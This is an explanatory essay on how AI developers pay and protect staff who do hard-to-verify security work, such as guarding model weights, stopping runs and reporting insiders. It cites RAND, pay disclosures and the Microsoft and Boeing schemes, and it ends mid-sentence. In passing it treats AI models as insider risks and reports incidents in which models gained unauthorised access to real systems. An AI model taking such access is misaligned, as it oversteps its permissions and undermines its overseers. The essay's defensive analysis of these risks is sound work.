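# Paying and protecting staff at AI developers for risky safety work that is hard to verify

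## The tasks, and why ordinary pay rewards them badly

Developers of advanced AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people to prevent the theft, sabotage and dangerous use of those models. Some of this work produces things a manager can inspect, such as a test report or repaired software. Much of it leaves almost nothing to see when it goes well, as when nobody copies the model, an evaluation ends without damage, or a colleague under suspicion turns out to be honest. These are hard-to-verify tasks, meaning that the employer cannot reliably judge their quality from what it sees, even afterwards.

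Ordinary pay consists of a salary, a yearly review, and bonuses, promotions and equity (a stake in the company) for people whose achievements stand out. This suits work that managers can see, but not safety work that is hard to verify. Some of that work also requires employees to delay colleagues, contradict a senior person or report their employer. Banks, oil companies, airlines, hospitals and nuclear power stations have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, so most of the evidence about pay and protection comes from them. There is little direct evidence from AI developers, and most of it dates from 2026.

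### Four tasks in one working day

The day of an invented but typical security engineer illustrates the tasks. Her first job is to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, noted that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost someone who already had its weights less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

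In the morning the engineer reviews access. For a developer that wants protection against criminal groups and its own disgruntled employees, RAND proposed letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on data output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Permissions would lapse unless renewed. She therefore has to tell some researchers who have done nothing wrong that they no longer have access. Next, she is the second of two people who must approve a change to the code that guards the weights. She can spend two hours reading all of it, or glance at it and approve it.

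Before lunch, a senior researcher asks her for a shortcut. He wants a full copy of the weights on another machine, where his usual debugging software works. The request is plausible because RAND noted that popular software for debugging and studying a model's inner workings gives users full access to the weights, which breaks the proposed limits. RAND also wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. She refuses, and his experiment is delayed by a week.

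After lunch an alarm goes off because a training run is sending out more data than usual. The cause may be a thief, a model acting outside its instructions or a badly configured log, and she doesn't have time to find out which. Stopping the run would leave machines idle and perhaps delay the work past a deadline. If the log was to blame, the stop would be a false alarm, meaning a stop or report that turns out to have involved no real danger. She may stop the run herself only if she has stop authority, the recognised right of a named person to halt a run, evaluation or service without asking first.

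Developers have written about stopping mostly as a company decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine contained conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting its development. The nine elements METR compared do not include an individual employee's right to halt a run. Yet the decision often falls to whoever is on shift, under time pressure and with poor information. It can be a decision to stop or to continue, as when OpenAI decided in June 2026 not to stop an evaluation.

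An employee may have to report a colleague who keeps asking for files that have nothing to do with his project. RAND cited a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people around the offender had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure comes from outside AI and leaves out innocent colleagues who behaved just as oddly. The employee may also have to report herself, for example for leaving a password where others could find it. RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to people without malice. The official US definition covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies it to AI models as well as to staff. Under no-blame reporting, an employer does not punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, but still punishes recklessness.

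The most dangerous report for her would be about her employer, for instance that a manager skipped a safety test and told a regulator it had been done. In a related case, RAND wanted staff at a highly protected developer to know whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, including someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official was involved. A person who makes such a report risks retaliation, meaning punishment for a report or refusal by dismissal, demotion, lost equity or exclusion.

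The engineer spends the last hour on confidential work. She has found and closed a way round the monitoring of the model weights, and she writes this up for the four people who may read it. RAND recommended that a developer facing capable state attackers treat the details of its weight security as sensitive and run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, partly for this reason, though all full-time employees receive the complete text. A researcher can show published papers to any future employer, but the engineer can say only that she worked in security for four years.

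### What security guidance asks of staff

Most later writing on the staff side of weight security starts from RAND's report, which is based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them security or other senior staff at leading AI companies. RAND set out five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might plausibly stop the priority operations of the most capable states. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 they become a central concern, and RAND asked for background checks on all employees, fresh screening every six months for those with access to weights, and training in recognising approaches by spies. At SL4 the security team would hold "unreasonable" power to refuse developers, product managers and the company's leadership.

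The interviewees disagreed about much of this. Among the measures at the two highest levels, they disagreed most about those that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to roughly the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The levels are therefore expert judgement about what would be needed, not evidence of what any developer does. Apart from bug bounties, which reward people who find and disclose flaws, none of the measures in RAND's five lists concerns how anyone is paid for careful work.

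Later documents have extended RAND's levels without replacing them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, two authorised people must be present at all times, and someone from the highest level must take part in every two-person approval that concerns the weights. Obligations rise with the level, from an ordinary non-disclosure agreement to restrictions that continue after employees leave the company. The draft also repeats a caution from American federal guidance that organisations should weigh the risk of two-person approval where safety requires an immediate response. That caution matters a good deal for the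 engineer with the alarm, because requiring a second signature makes theft harder but also delays a stop.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) turned from model weights to the methods that make AI systems better, some of which an employee can give away in a short conversation. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that each person has only what the job needs. At the upper security levels, they also foresee limits on remote work, travel and communication, which would affect employees' daily and private lives.

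The burden of vetting has also grown. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and its priorities include vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. (Several of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security.) Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national programme. Vetting concerns who gets the job, however, and cannot determine how carefully that person works day to day. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger from insiders, and foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

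### Three difficulties

In economists' terms, the AI developer is a principal, which wants something done, and the engineer is an agent, who does it and knows more about how it was done. The developer can base pay only on what it observes. This works tolerably well for salespeople, because sales are a fair guide to effort, but it works badly for engineers whose safety work is hard to verify.

One difficulty is that bad outcomes are rare. A count of breaches or injuries is a lagging indicator, which means it measures harm that has already happened. The count of weight thefts may well be zero in most years, whether or not staff take care. A theft may also go undetected. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a bonus for a year with no recorded theft can reward staff for a year in which someone stole the weights.

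Another problem is that care is a hidden action, meaning that the employer cannot observe it and so cannot pay for it directly. An approver who reads every line leaves the same log entry as one who just clicks. A manager who checks the times learns only how long the window was open. Employers can partly solve this with leading indicators, which measure precautions taken before any harm occurs, such as drills passed or flaws fixed on time. RAND's lists include several items that could be used to build such indicators, including fake phishing messages that the security team sends to colleagues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a summary of staff breaches of security rules, whether malicious or not, which would serve the same purpose as long as staff keep admitting to them.

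AI developers are also trying to make more of the work visible. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical development activities and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. If it succeeds, fewer actions will stay hidden, but it will be harder to tell from the records whether someone's judgement was good. They may show that the engineer refused the senior researcher and how long the refusal delayed him, but nobody will know whether that copy would have leaked. Anthropic describes security as getting a large number of small things right, and any bonus formula can cover only a few of them.

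The person who acts may also lose by it personally. The engineer's refusal annoyed someone who may later have a say in her promotion, and stopping a run can delay a launch that the value of her equity depends on. The benefit of preventing a theft goes to the company and the public. RAND pointed out that a developer's security decisions can have consequences far beyond its own finances, so even the employer has reason to value care less than society does. When an employee's report is about the employer, the employer may not want it made at all and is unlikely to design a bonus scheme that rewards it.

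Many organisations give this kind of work to a control function, meaning staff who check or restrain others' work, such as security, risk, compliance and internal audit. The engineer may then have a manager who wants her to say no, but the manager still has to work out whether she does so at the right times.

### What five clean years prove

A clean record reveals little about whether staff worked carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that careful work cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 2%, that the years are independent, and that every theft is discovered at once. The chance of five clean years is then about 90% with careful work and about 82% without it.

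| | With care | Without care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in one year | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of five clean years | 90% | 82% |
| Chance of at least one theft in five years | 10% | 18% |

An employer who initially thinks a team is equally likely to be careful or careless should be 53% confident that it is careful after five years without a theft. Reaching 95% confidence on that evidence alone would take about 143 years. A theft is more informative, but it can still mislead. If careful and careless teams are equally common, about a third of the teams that suffer a theft within five years are careful, and an employer who punishes teams because of a theft alone will punish them too.

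Using the same numbers, suppose the employer promises each team member $100,000 if five years pass with no known theft. A member of a careless team still has an 82% chance of collecting. If the whole team takes care, that chance rises by about nine percentage points, which is worth about $8,900 to each member, or less than $1,800 a year. On a team of 50 whose members contribute equally to its care, one person who slacks while the others do not loses less than $200 in expected bonus over the five years. If half of all thefts stay undiscovered for the whole period, the chance of collecting becomes 95% for a careful team and 90% for a careless one, and the incentive falls by almost half.

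More frequent events distinguish careful staff from careless staff much faster. Suppose the employer counts failed security drills, and the yearly chance of failing is 20% for careful staff and 40% for careless staff. Careful staff then have a 33% chance of going five years without a failure, compared with 8% for careless staff, a ratio of about four to one. This makes leading indicators such as drill results attractive for setting bonuses, but using them assumes that people who pass drills also guard the weights well when nobody is testing them.

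### Four answers and three questions

Employers in other industries have tried four main approaches. The first is to pay staff more when indicators of safety and security improve. The second is to pay a good fixed salary and rely on experienced colleagues to judge the work. The third is deferred pay, which staff earn now but receive later, often on conditions, and can lose if harm comes to light. The employer then cancels what it has not yet paid (forfeiture) or demands back what it has (a clawback). The fourth is to protect and recognise people who refuse work, stop it or report a problem in good faith, so that they keep their jobs, equity and reputations even when the alarm was false.

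These answers can be combined, but their supporters disagree on three questions about how people behave. Do safety bonuses reduce harm, or only reports of harm? Will staff stop a run when the signs are unclear and their own pay or standing is at stake? Do reporting channels and cash rewards bring hidden problems to light, or do the people who know about them stay silent anyway?

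## How AI developers pay their staff now

AI developers pay their technical staff a salary and a large amount of equity. The equity vests, meaning that employees gain ownership of it in instalments, and usually the only condition is that they stay at the company. Such pay rewards people for joining, for staying and for whatever raises the company's value. Public information about this pay comes mostly from press reports on OpenAI and from the documents Anthropic filed in October and November 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

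### OpenAI's stock, bonuses and salaries

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, took the figure from the Wall Street Journal and put total stock pay at 46.2% of the company's revenue. Google came closest among earlier technology start-ups, with about a sixth of that average when it went public, after adjustment for inflation. Fore saw the grants as a way to keep staff whom rivals were trying to hire. The average is a poor guide to a typical engineer's stock pay, since a few very large grants to senior researchers can raise it substantially.

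In August 2025, according to press reports, OpenAI gave one-off bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers while competitors were trying to hire them. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees had to work for six months before any of their equity vested. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any vested equity. OpenAI presumably had bold research in mind, but the change also helps a security engineer who refuses a senior colleague's request in her third month. If she loses her job for refusing, she should at least have some vested equity.

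In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, an executive who works to reduce harms from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Rogelberg mentioned no bonus for results and gave no figure for the equity. If the grant was near the company average, most of the pay of the person responsible for warning about dangerous models would depend on the company's value. By contrast, the chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no equity in OpenAI in early 2026 and had earned a salary of $76,001 in 2024, according to Fore.

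OpenAI has not yet published the kind of pay information that a listed company must disclose. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish news report, says that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. A confidential filing can stay private for months. Anthropic submitted its own on 1 June, as *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted, and published a version only on 26 October. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush to go public, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

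OpenAI's management has asked staff to put projects that bring in revenue soon ahead of those that enlarge the user base. NTV, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an early December 2026 memo to staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months. The company's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Neither report says whether the memo covered safety teams. Even if it did not, when security engineers ask colleagues to delay work by a week, those colleagues will now often have a six-month deadline to meet.

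### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic grants its employees restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of a share once certain conditions are met. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* described two conditions. The first is service, which for most awards means four years. The second, called "performance-based", required only that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) take effect, and set no target for the employee's work. American law requires this legal step before a company sells shares to the public in an IPO.

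Until the IPO, that condition gave staff a shared interest in the listing. An employee who delayed the listing by halting work or reporting a problem would have delayed the shares of every colleague who held these RSUs. The November IPO removed that pressure, and most existing awards now depend only on continued service.

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic expected to record a further $23.7 billion in costs for RSUs, over a weighted average of 2.1 years, and about $3.1 billion for other equity awards. These are accounting costs, and the shares may be worth far more to the staff. In February 2026 Anthropic granted its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, options to buy shares at $17.66 each, and nine months later the public paid $83 a share.

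The executives' awards work in much the same way. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at $17.96 million and president Daniela Amodei's at $16.41 million. Each received RSUs valued at $9.26 million and options valued at $4.03 million. If the IPO went ahead, one-twelfth of the RSUs were due to vest in February 2026 and more each quarter after that. The options vested monthly through 2025. According to a second Financial Express article, Rao's 2026 RSUs depend on his continued employment and on the IPO going ahead.

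Rao's older options show how much an executive's wealth can depend on the share price. He joined in 2024 with 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. At the end of 2025 he still held about 13.9 million, including 8.2 million that had not vested, which Anthropic valued at about $134 million. If he kept all 13.9 million until the IPO, they would be worth about $1.1 billion at the IPO price, after subtracting what he would pay for the shares. A 1% fall in that price would cost him more than $11 million.

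Anthropic has also created bodies that could restrain commercial pressure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, so he could easily bring safety findings into decisions about pay. None of these press accounts describes a rule that requires him to. From 2027 outside directors will receive $325,000 in stock and $100,000 in cash each year. By contrast, the trustees who elect most of the board are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and their chair receives a fixed fee.

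Ordinary employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters but no financial rights. The shares may give employees some say, but they don't change what employees lose when work is stopped or refused.

Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell their shares, and the co-founders and other large holders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, 19 November. Dina (2026) also reported this employee allowance in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

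Staff previously depended on the company to arrange share sales. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff, capped at $2 million a person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Only people with at least two years' service qualified, so the buyback also rewarded staying.

### No published bonus for stopping, guarding or reporting

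As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to publish a bonus for stopping a run, guarding model weights or reporting a problem, though Microsoft, which also develops AI models, links some pay to security in general. Such bonuses could still exist. American disclosure rules cover the pay of directors and a few top executives, so a security engineer's bonus would not normally appear in a filing. A manager can also reward a sensible refusal with a good yearly review, a promotion or a one-off payment without telling anyone outside the team. Developers might also have a security reason to keep quiet, because outsiders could learn from the terms of a bonus for guarding weights which staff do it and which events the company counts as failures.

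The evidence on the three Anthropic executives is better. The parts of their 2025 pay that Financial Express listed add up to the reported totals, so those totals include no cash bonus, for safety or for sales. However, this evidence comes from a press summary covering one year. The board could also consider safety when deciding how much stock to grant, without writing it into a formula.

A secret reward would in any case do little to influence the engineer with the alarm. Money can affect her decision only if she knows about it beforehand and trusts that a false alarm will not count against her. A company could tell its staff about the reward and the protection for false alarms without telling the public, but a surprise thank-you payment that nobody else hears about will not change what the next person on shift does.

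### What a pause costs someone with equity

Suppose an employee holds $5 million of equity, a little more than three years of stock pay at OpenAI's 2025 average, and believes that a pause would cut the company's value by 1%. She would expect the pause to cost her $50,000 on paper, and she would lose that money for good only if she sold before the price recovered.

A 1% fall is large for a single pause, though. At its IPO price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and restricted shares, so 1% of its value was $15 billion. If a pause leaves $1 million of machine time idle, an employee with $5 million of Anthropic's equity bears about $3 of the loss. Even a $1 billion loss would cost her only about $3,300. Equity therefore gives staff almost no reason to avoid a routine pause, and the prospect of annoying a colleague probably matters more to them than the share price.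 Equity gives them a much stronger reason to avoid a pause that could delay a major release or frighten investors.

The same equity can also give her a reason to stop, because a serious incident might cut the company's value by far more than a pause would. Suppose a theft of the weights would cut the company's value by 20%, or $1 million of her holding, and stopping the run would prevent the theft. Stopping is then in her financial interest if she thinks the chance of a real theft is above 5%. That threshold falls to 2% if the theft would halve the company's value, and rises to 20% if it would cut the value by only 5%.

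This argument depends on investors noticing an incident and caring about it, and the limited evidence from 2026 gives it little support. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In November investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in an earlier private funding round, so the incidents did not make its staff visibly poorer. The value might have risen further without them, and the theft of model weights could alarm investors much more.

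Timing weakens the argument further. An employee who plans to sell when the 180 days end, in about May 2027, has reason to care about the price that month. A pause could lower it at once, whereas a theft might stay undiscovered until long after she has sold. The price also moves a lot for other reasons. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 at one point and stood 45% above that on 3 December, according to the Wall Street Journal's story in Hindustan Times. Shares worth $5 million that day had been worth less than $3.5 million at their low. With swings that large, few employees could tell whether a particular pause had cost them money, although the fear of a loss might still influence them beforehand.

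Staff with equity have put pressure on a board before. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, this seemed likely to destroy a valuation of more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* listed OpenAI's staff, "who held valuable equity in the company", among those who pressed for his return, along with Microsoft and venture capitalists. Altman returned within five days. The staff may have acted as much from loyalty to him or distrust of the board as from financial interest, and TIME's account doesn't provide enough evidence to separate these motives.

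Anthropic's leaders have promised to accept the cost of pauses. On the day of the IPO, Dario Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He and the other co-founders are unusually free to keep that promise, because together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and, Fore reported, all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, nevertheless urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. An engineer further down the company also needs to know whether the manager who writes her next review will take the same view as the chief executive.

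### Moving people to security work

In 2026 Anthropic greatly increased its security work by reassigning staff. From early April its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The post does not mention pay, so it does not show whether staff received bonuses for this work.

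Reassignment addresses one problem that bonuses are meant to solve. An engineer who takes time from product work to tidy access permissions normally falls behind on the work her manager sees and rewards. If the company makes security her job and pauses new features, she loses much less by doing it carefully. She may still worry about missing a launch that would have helped her promotion, and Anthropic has not said how it treated the months of security work in performance reviews.

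Anthropic did set measurable targets, in the form of strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before it returned to its former work. Most had done so by early summer. The company reported that fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and that computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default. An employer can easily check such changes. But for a team that wants to return to its former work, exit criteria act somewhat like a bonus for meeting them quickly, and dangers outside the criteria can go unnoticed.

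Something like that happened at Anthropic, although nobody has shown that the criteria caused it. The company wrote that its spring effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran for it. The three incidents it reported on 30 July took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to them. Its teams could therefore meet all their targets while a serious weakness remained elsewhere.

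### What the EU Code says about incentives

The European Union addresses staff incentives at AI developers in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, companies that sign the chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". They also commit to ensuring that the people responsible for managing a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control, take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

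The measure then gives examples of signs of a healthy culture. One is that the company sets incentives for the staff who assess and reduce these risks, and gives them enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Independence matters because an evaluator on a fixed salary still has a reason to find the model safe if the head of product launches writes her yearly review.

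Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, and Meta declined. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models against theft. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies have to show it another way. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine companies for breaches from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

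The passage on incentives obliges even signatories only weakly, because it appears only as an example of an indicator. A developer would not break the Code merely by paying its security staff in the ordinary way. If the Commission asked about its risk culture, the developer could cite fixed salaries, a separate chain of command for evaluators or stock that staff lose after misconduct. The measure does not require any share of pay to depend on safety, or address whether equity in the developer encourages excessive risk-taking, although equity is the largest part of many employees' pay.

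## The case for paying on measured safety and security

The argument for paying on measured safety starts from the fact that AI developers already reward the people who build and sell models, through equity, promotions and yearly reviews. An engineer who is rewarded for launches but not for access reviews will tend to put off the reviews, even if she is neither greedy nor lazy.

Larger rewards for general performance can also widen the gap. In November 2026, Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, told staff that its strongest performers would get additional stock and that managers would hold formal talks with people who fell short. According to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*, the company gave intense competition in AI as a reason. Unless managers count careful security work as strong performance, larger rewards mean that employees stand to lose more by spending time on it.

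A security target can help even if the bonus attached to it is small. An engineer who refuses a senior colleague's shortcut can point to a goal the company set, and her manager, who probably shares the target, has a reason to ask about access reviews. If security is left out of the bonus, money still influences the decision because the rewards for shipping remain. The case for a target depends on finding something to measure that careful staff do better than careless staff.

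### Which signals belong in a contract

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out which measures an employer should use in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, an employee chooses how much effort to make, and the employer sees only signals that depend partly on effort and partly on luck. The employee dislikes risk, so pay that swings with luck has a cost: the employer must offer more on average to make the job acceptable. The best contract satisfies this condition for every pair of signals x and y:

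1 / u′(w(x, y)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

Here w is the pay given the two signals, x and y, and u′ is the value to the employee of one more dollar at that pay. λ is set so that the job is attractive enough to accept, and μ, which is positive, reflects how hard it is to get the desired effort, a. f is the probability of seeing x and y at that effort, and f_a is the rate at which it changes as effort rises. Pay rises with the fraction, which is positive for results that extra effort makes more likely and negative for results that it makes less likely.

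The informativeness principle follows from this condition. Suppose x is whether anyone is known to have stolen the weights, and y is the result of a security drill. The drill belongs in the contract if, for a given x, its result changes the fraction, which means the employer can learn something about effort from it that the theft record doesn't show. Otherwise, paying on the drill only makes pay riskier. An imperfect measure can meet this test, since a drill that careless people sometimes pass still carries some information. The employer can learn almost nothing from the company's share price about whether an approver read the code, so equity is a poor way to pay for careful reading.

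A better signal can save the employer a lot of money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one engineer guards the weights alone, and the employer wants her to earn $8,000 a year more on average if she is careful. Suppose also that care again cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 2%. A bonus for a year without theft would have to be $400,000, and a careful engineer would collect $392,000 a year on average. Now suppose the employer instead runs four unannounced drills a year, with failure rates again of 20% for careful staff and 40% for careless staff. A bonus of $10,000 for each pass gives her the same incentive, and a careful engineer collects $32,000 a year on average. The employer could recover some of the difference by cutting her salary, but few engineers would want a job in which a single theft they could not have prevented wiped out most of their pay.

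Holmström's result relies on a model in which the employer knows how each signal depends on effort and the employee can improve the signal only through effort. But staff can look for easier ways to pass a drill once money depends on it, so a drill that separated careful from careless people in a trial may do so less well in the first year of bonuses. The model also has only one kind of effort, an assumption Holmström later dropped in the multitask model that supports the case for fixed pay.

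### Microsoft puts security into pay

Microsoft's pay scheme is a well-documented example from a company that develops AI models, but it covers cybersecurity across the whole business, and the published criteria do not single out model weights.

In May 2024, after two break-ins, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. One was a 2023 intrusion into its Exchange Online email service, which a US government review board concluded in April 2024 had been preventable, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. In the other, hackers working for a state stole information and used it to reach some of the company's source code repositories, according to Quartz. In August 2024 Microsoft's head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, told staff that security would become a core priority for every employee and part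 of performance reviews.

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before their annual vote, gave the details for top executives. Security became one of five measures for their yearly cash bonus starting in fiscal year 2025, which began in July 2024. To add it, Microsoft merged two older categories, on products and on customers, so the weight of financial results did not change. The dollar column below shows what each measure was worth to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, if he exactly met expectations. His salary was $2.5 million and his target bonus was three times that.

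| Cash bonus measure, fiscal 2025 | Weight for Nadella | Value to Nadella at target | Weight for other named executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35% | $2,625,000 | 25% |
| Operating income | 35% | $2,625,000 | 25% |
| Security | 10% | $750,000 | 16.67% |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | $750,000 | 16.67% |
| Culture | 10% | $750,000 | 16.66% |

However, most of Nadella's pay comes from stock, with a target of $50 million a year. In fiscal 2025, the performance measures for that stock all tracked revenue growth, with a further adjustment for shareholder returns. Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services alone had a weight of 15%, worth $7.5 million at target, or ten times as much as security. Although Microsoft calls security its top priority, it made up only 1.25% of Nadella's total target pay and about 1.8% of that of the chief financial officer, Amy Hood.

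For ordinary staff, Microsoft reported only that security had become "a dimension of rewards decisions across the Company", without giving a weight or formula. A manager could treat a security goal as decisive or as a formality, and outsiders can't tell which is more common. This matters for the engineer because her manager has far more influence on her pay than any measure in the chief executive's contract.

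The largest known effect of security on an executive's pay at Microsoft was a bonus cut that Nadella requested, outside the pay formula. For fiscal 2024, the old measures produced a cash bonus of $10.66 million for him. He asked the board to reduce it because of the changes that cybersecurity threats had made necessary, and the board paid $5.2 million. The cut of $5.46 million was more than three times the $1.5 million difference in pay between the worst and best possible security scores under the new scheme. Without his request, Nadella would have received 142% of his target bonus for a year in which a government board publicly criticised Microsoft's security.

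A year later, Microsoft published his first security score, 140% of target on a scale that runs to 200%. It was the lowest of his three operational performance scores, below products and customers (160%) and culture (155%). The three averaged 151.67%, the same as in the year before security became a category. His cash bonus rose to $9.56 million, partly because of strong financial results, according to GeekWire. With a security score of zero, he would still have received about $8.5 million, well above his reduced 2024 bonus.

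Judgement also played a large part in the security score. Microsoft published a threshold of $273.2 billion, a target of $290.64 billion and a maximum of $306.63 billion for revenue, but for security it listed topics such as reducing risk, responding faster and building a "security mindset culture", followed by examples of what Nadella had done. These included devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, the company-wide security programme, and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. The examples show effort and spending, but shareholders cannot tell from them why the score was 140% rather than 100% or 180%.

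In 2026 Nadella's total pay fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that weaker Xbox revenue had reduced his cash bonus. But *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* (Rediff) puts that bonus at $10.3 million, more than he received for 2025. Under the 2025 scheme, Xbox revenue had its own weight only in the stock award, so either Microsoft changed the scheme or the report mixed up the two kinds of pay. If security kept its 10% weight, even a drop from a perfect score to zero would have reduced his total pay by less than 2%.

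It is harder to tell whether any of this made Microsoft safer. In Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Nadella put security first among three priorities and claimed significant progress. The initiative's own reports contain figures an auditor could check. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate areas of its cloud through which attackers can get in. In April 2025 it reported that 92% of employees' productivity accounts used sign-in methods that resist phishing, and that 5 of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete.

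The new bonus cannot explain much of the work reported in September 2024, because the fiscal year had begun only in July. The company was also under pressure from the US government and large customers, and it was spending heavily on security anyway. The figures also don't measure how often attackers succeeded. In July 2025, just after the security category's first year ended, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that its first patches had not fully fixed. Neither this one incident nor the completed objectives are enough to tell whether the scheme worked.

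### Boeing gives safety a larger share

In March 2024, two months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, Boeing told staff in its commercial aircraft business that safety and quality would determine 60% of their annual bonus score. Previously, financial results had counted for 75% of the score and operational goals, including safety and quality, for 25%. The change applied to ordinary salaried staff as well as executives.

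A 60% weight gives a manager a real reason to accept a late aircraft in exchange for a better one. An aircraft maker also has more to measure than a team guarding model weights, because inspectors find defects every week and can count the jobs that workers finish out of order. But Boeing is as hard to learn from as Microsoft. The US aviation regulator limited production of the 737 MAX and increased its inspections, and Boeing replaced its chief executive in the same year, so later changes in quality cannot be attributed to the bonus.

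### Making hidden work partly checkable

A team that guards model weights has no weekly count of defects, so its employer has to create tests that show how careful the team is. Airports do this with baggage screeners, because real bombs are far too rare to show who is paying attention. On every shift, software can insert the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and record whether the screener spots it.

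An AI developer could use the same idea in several places:

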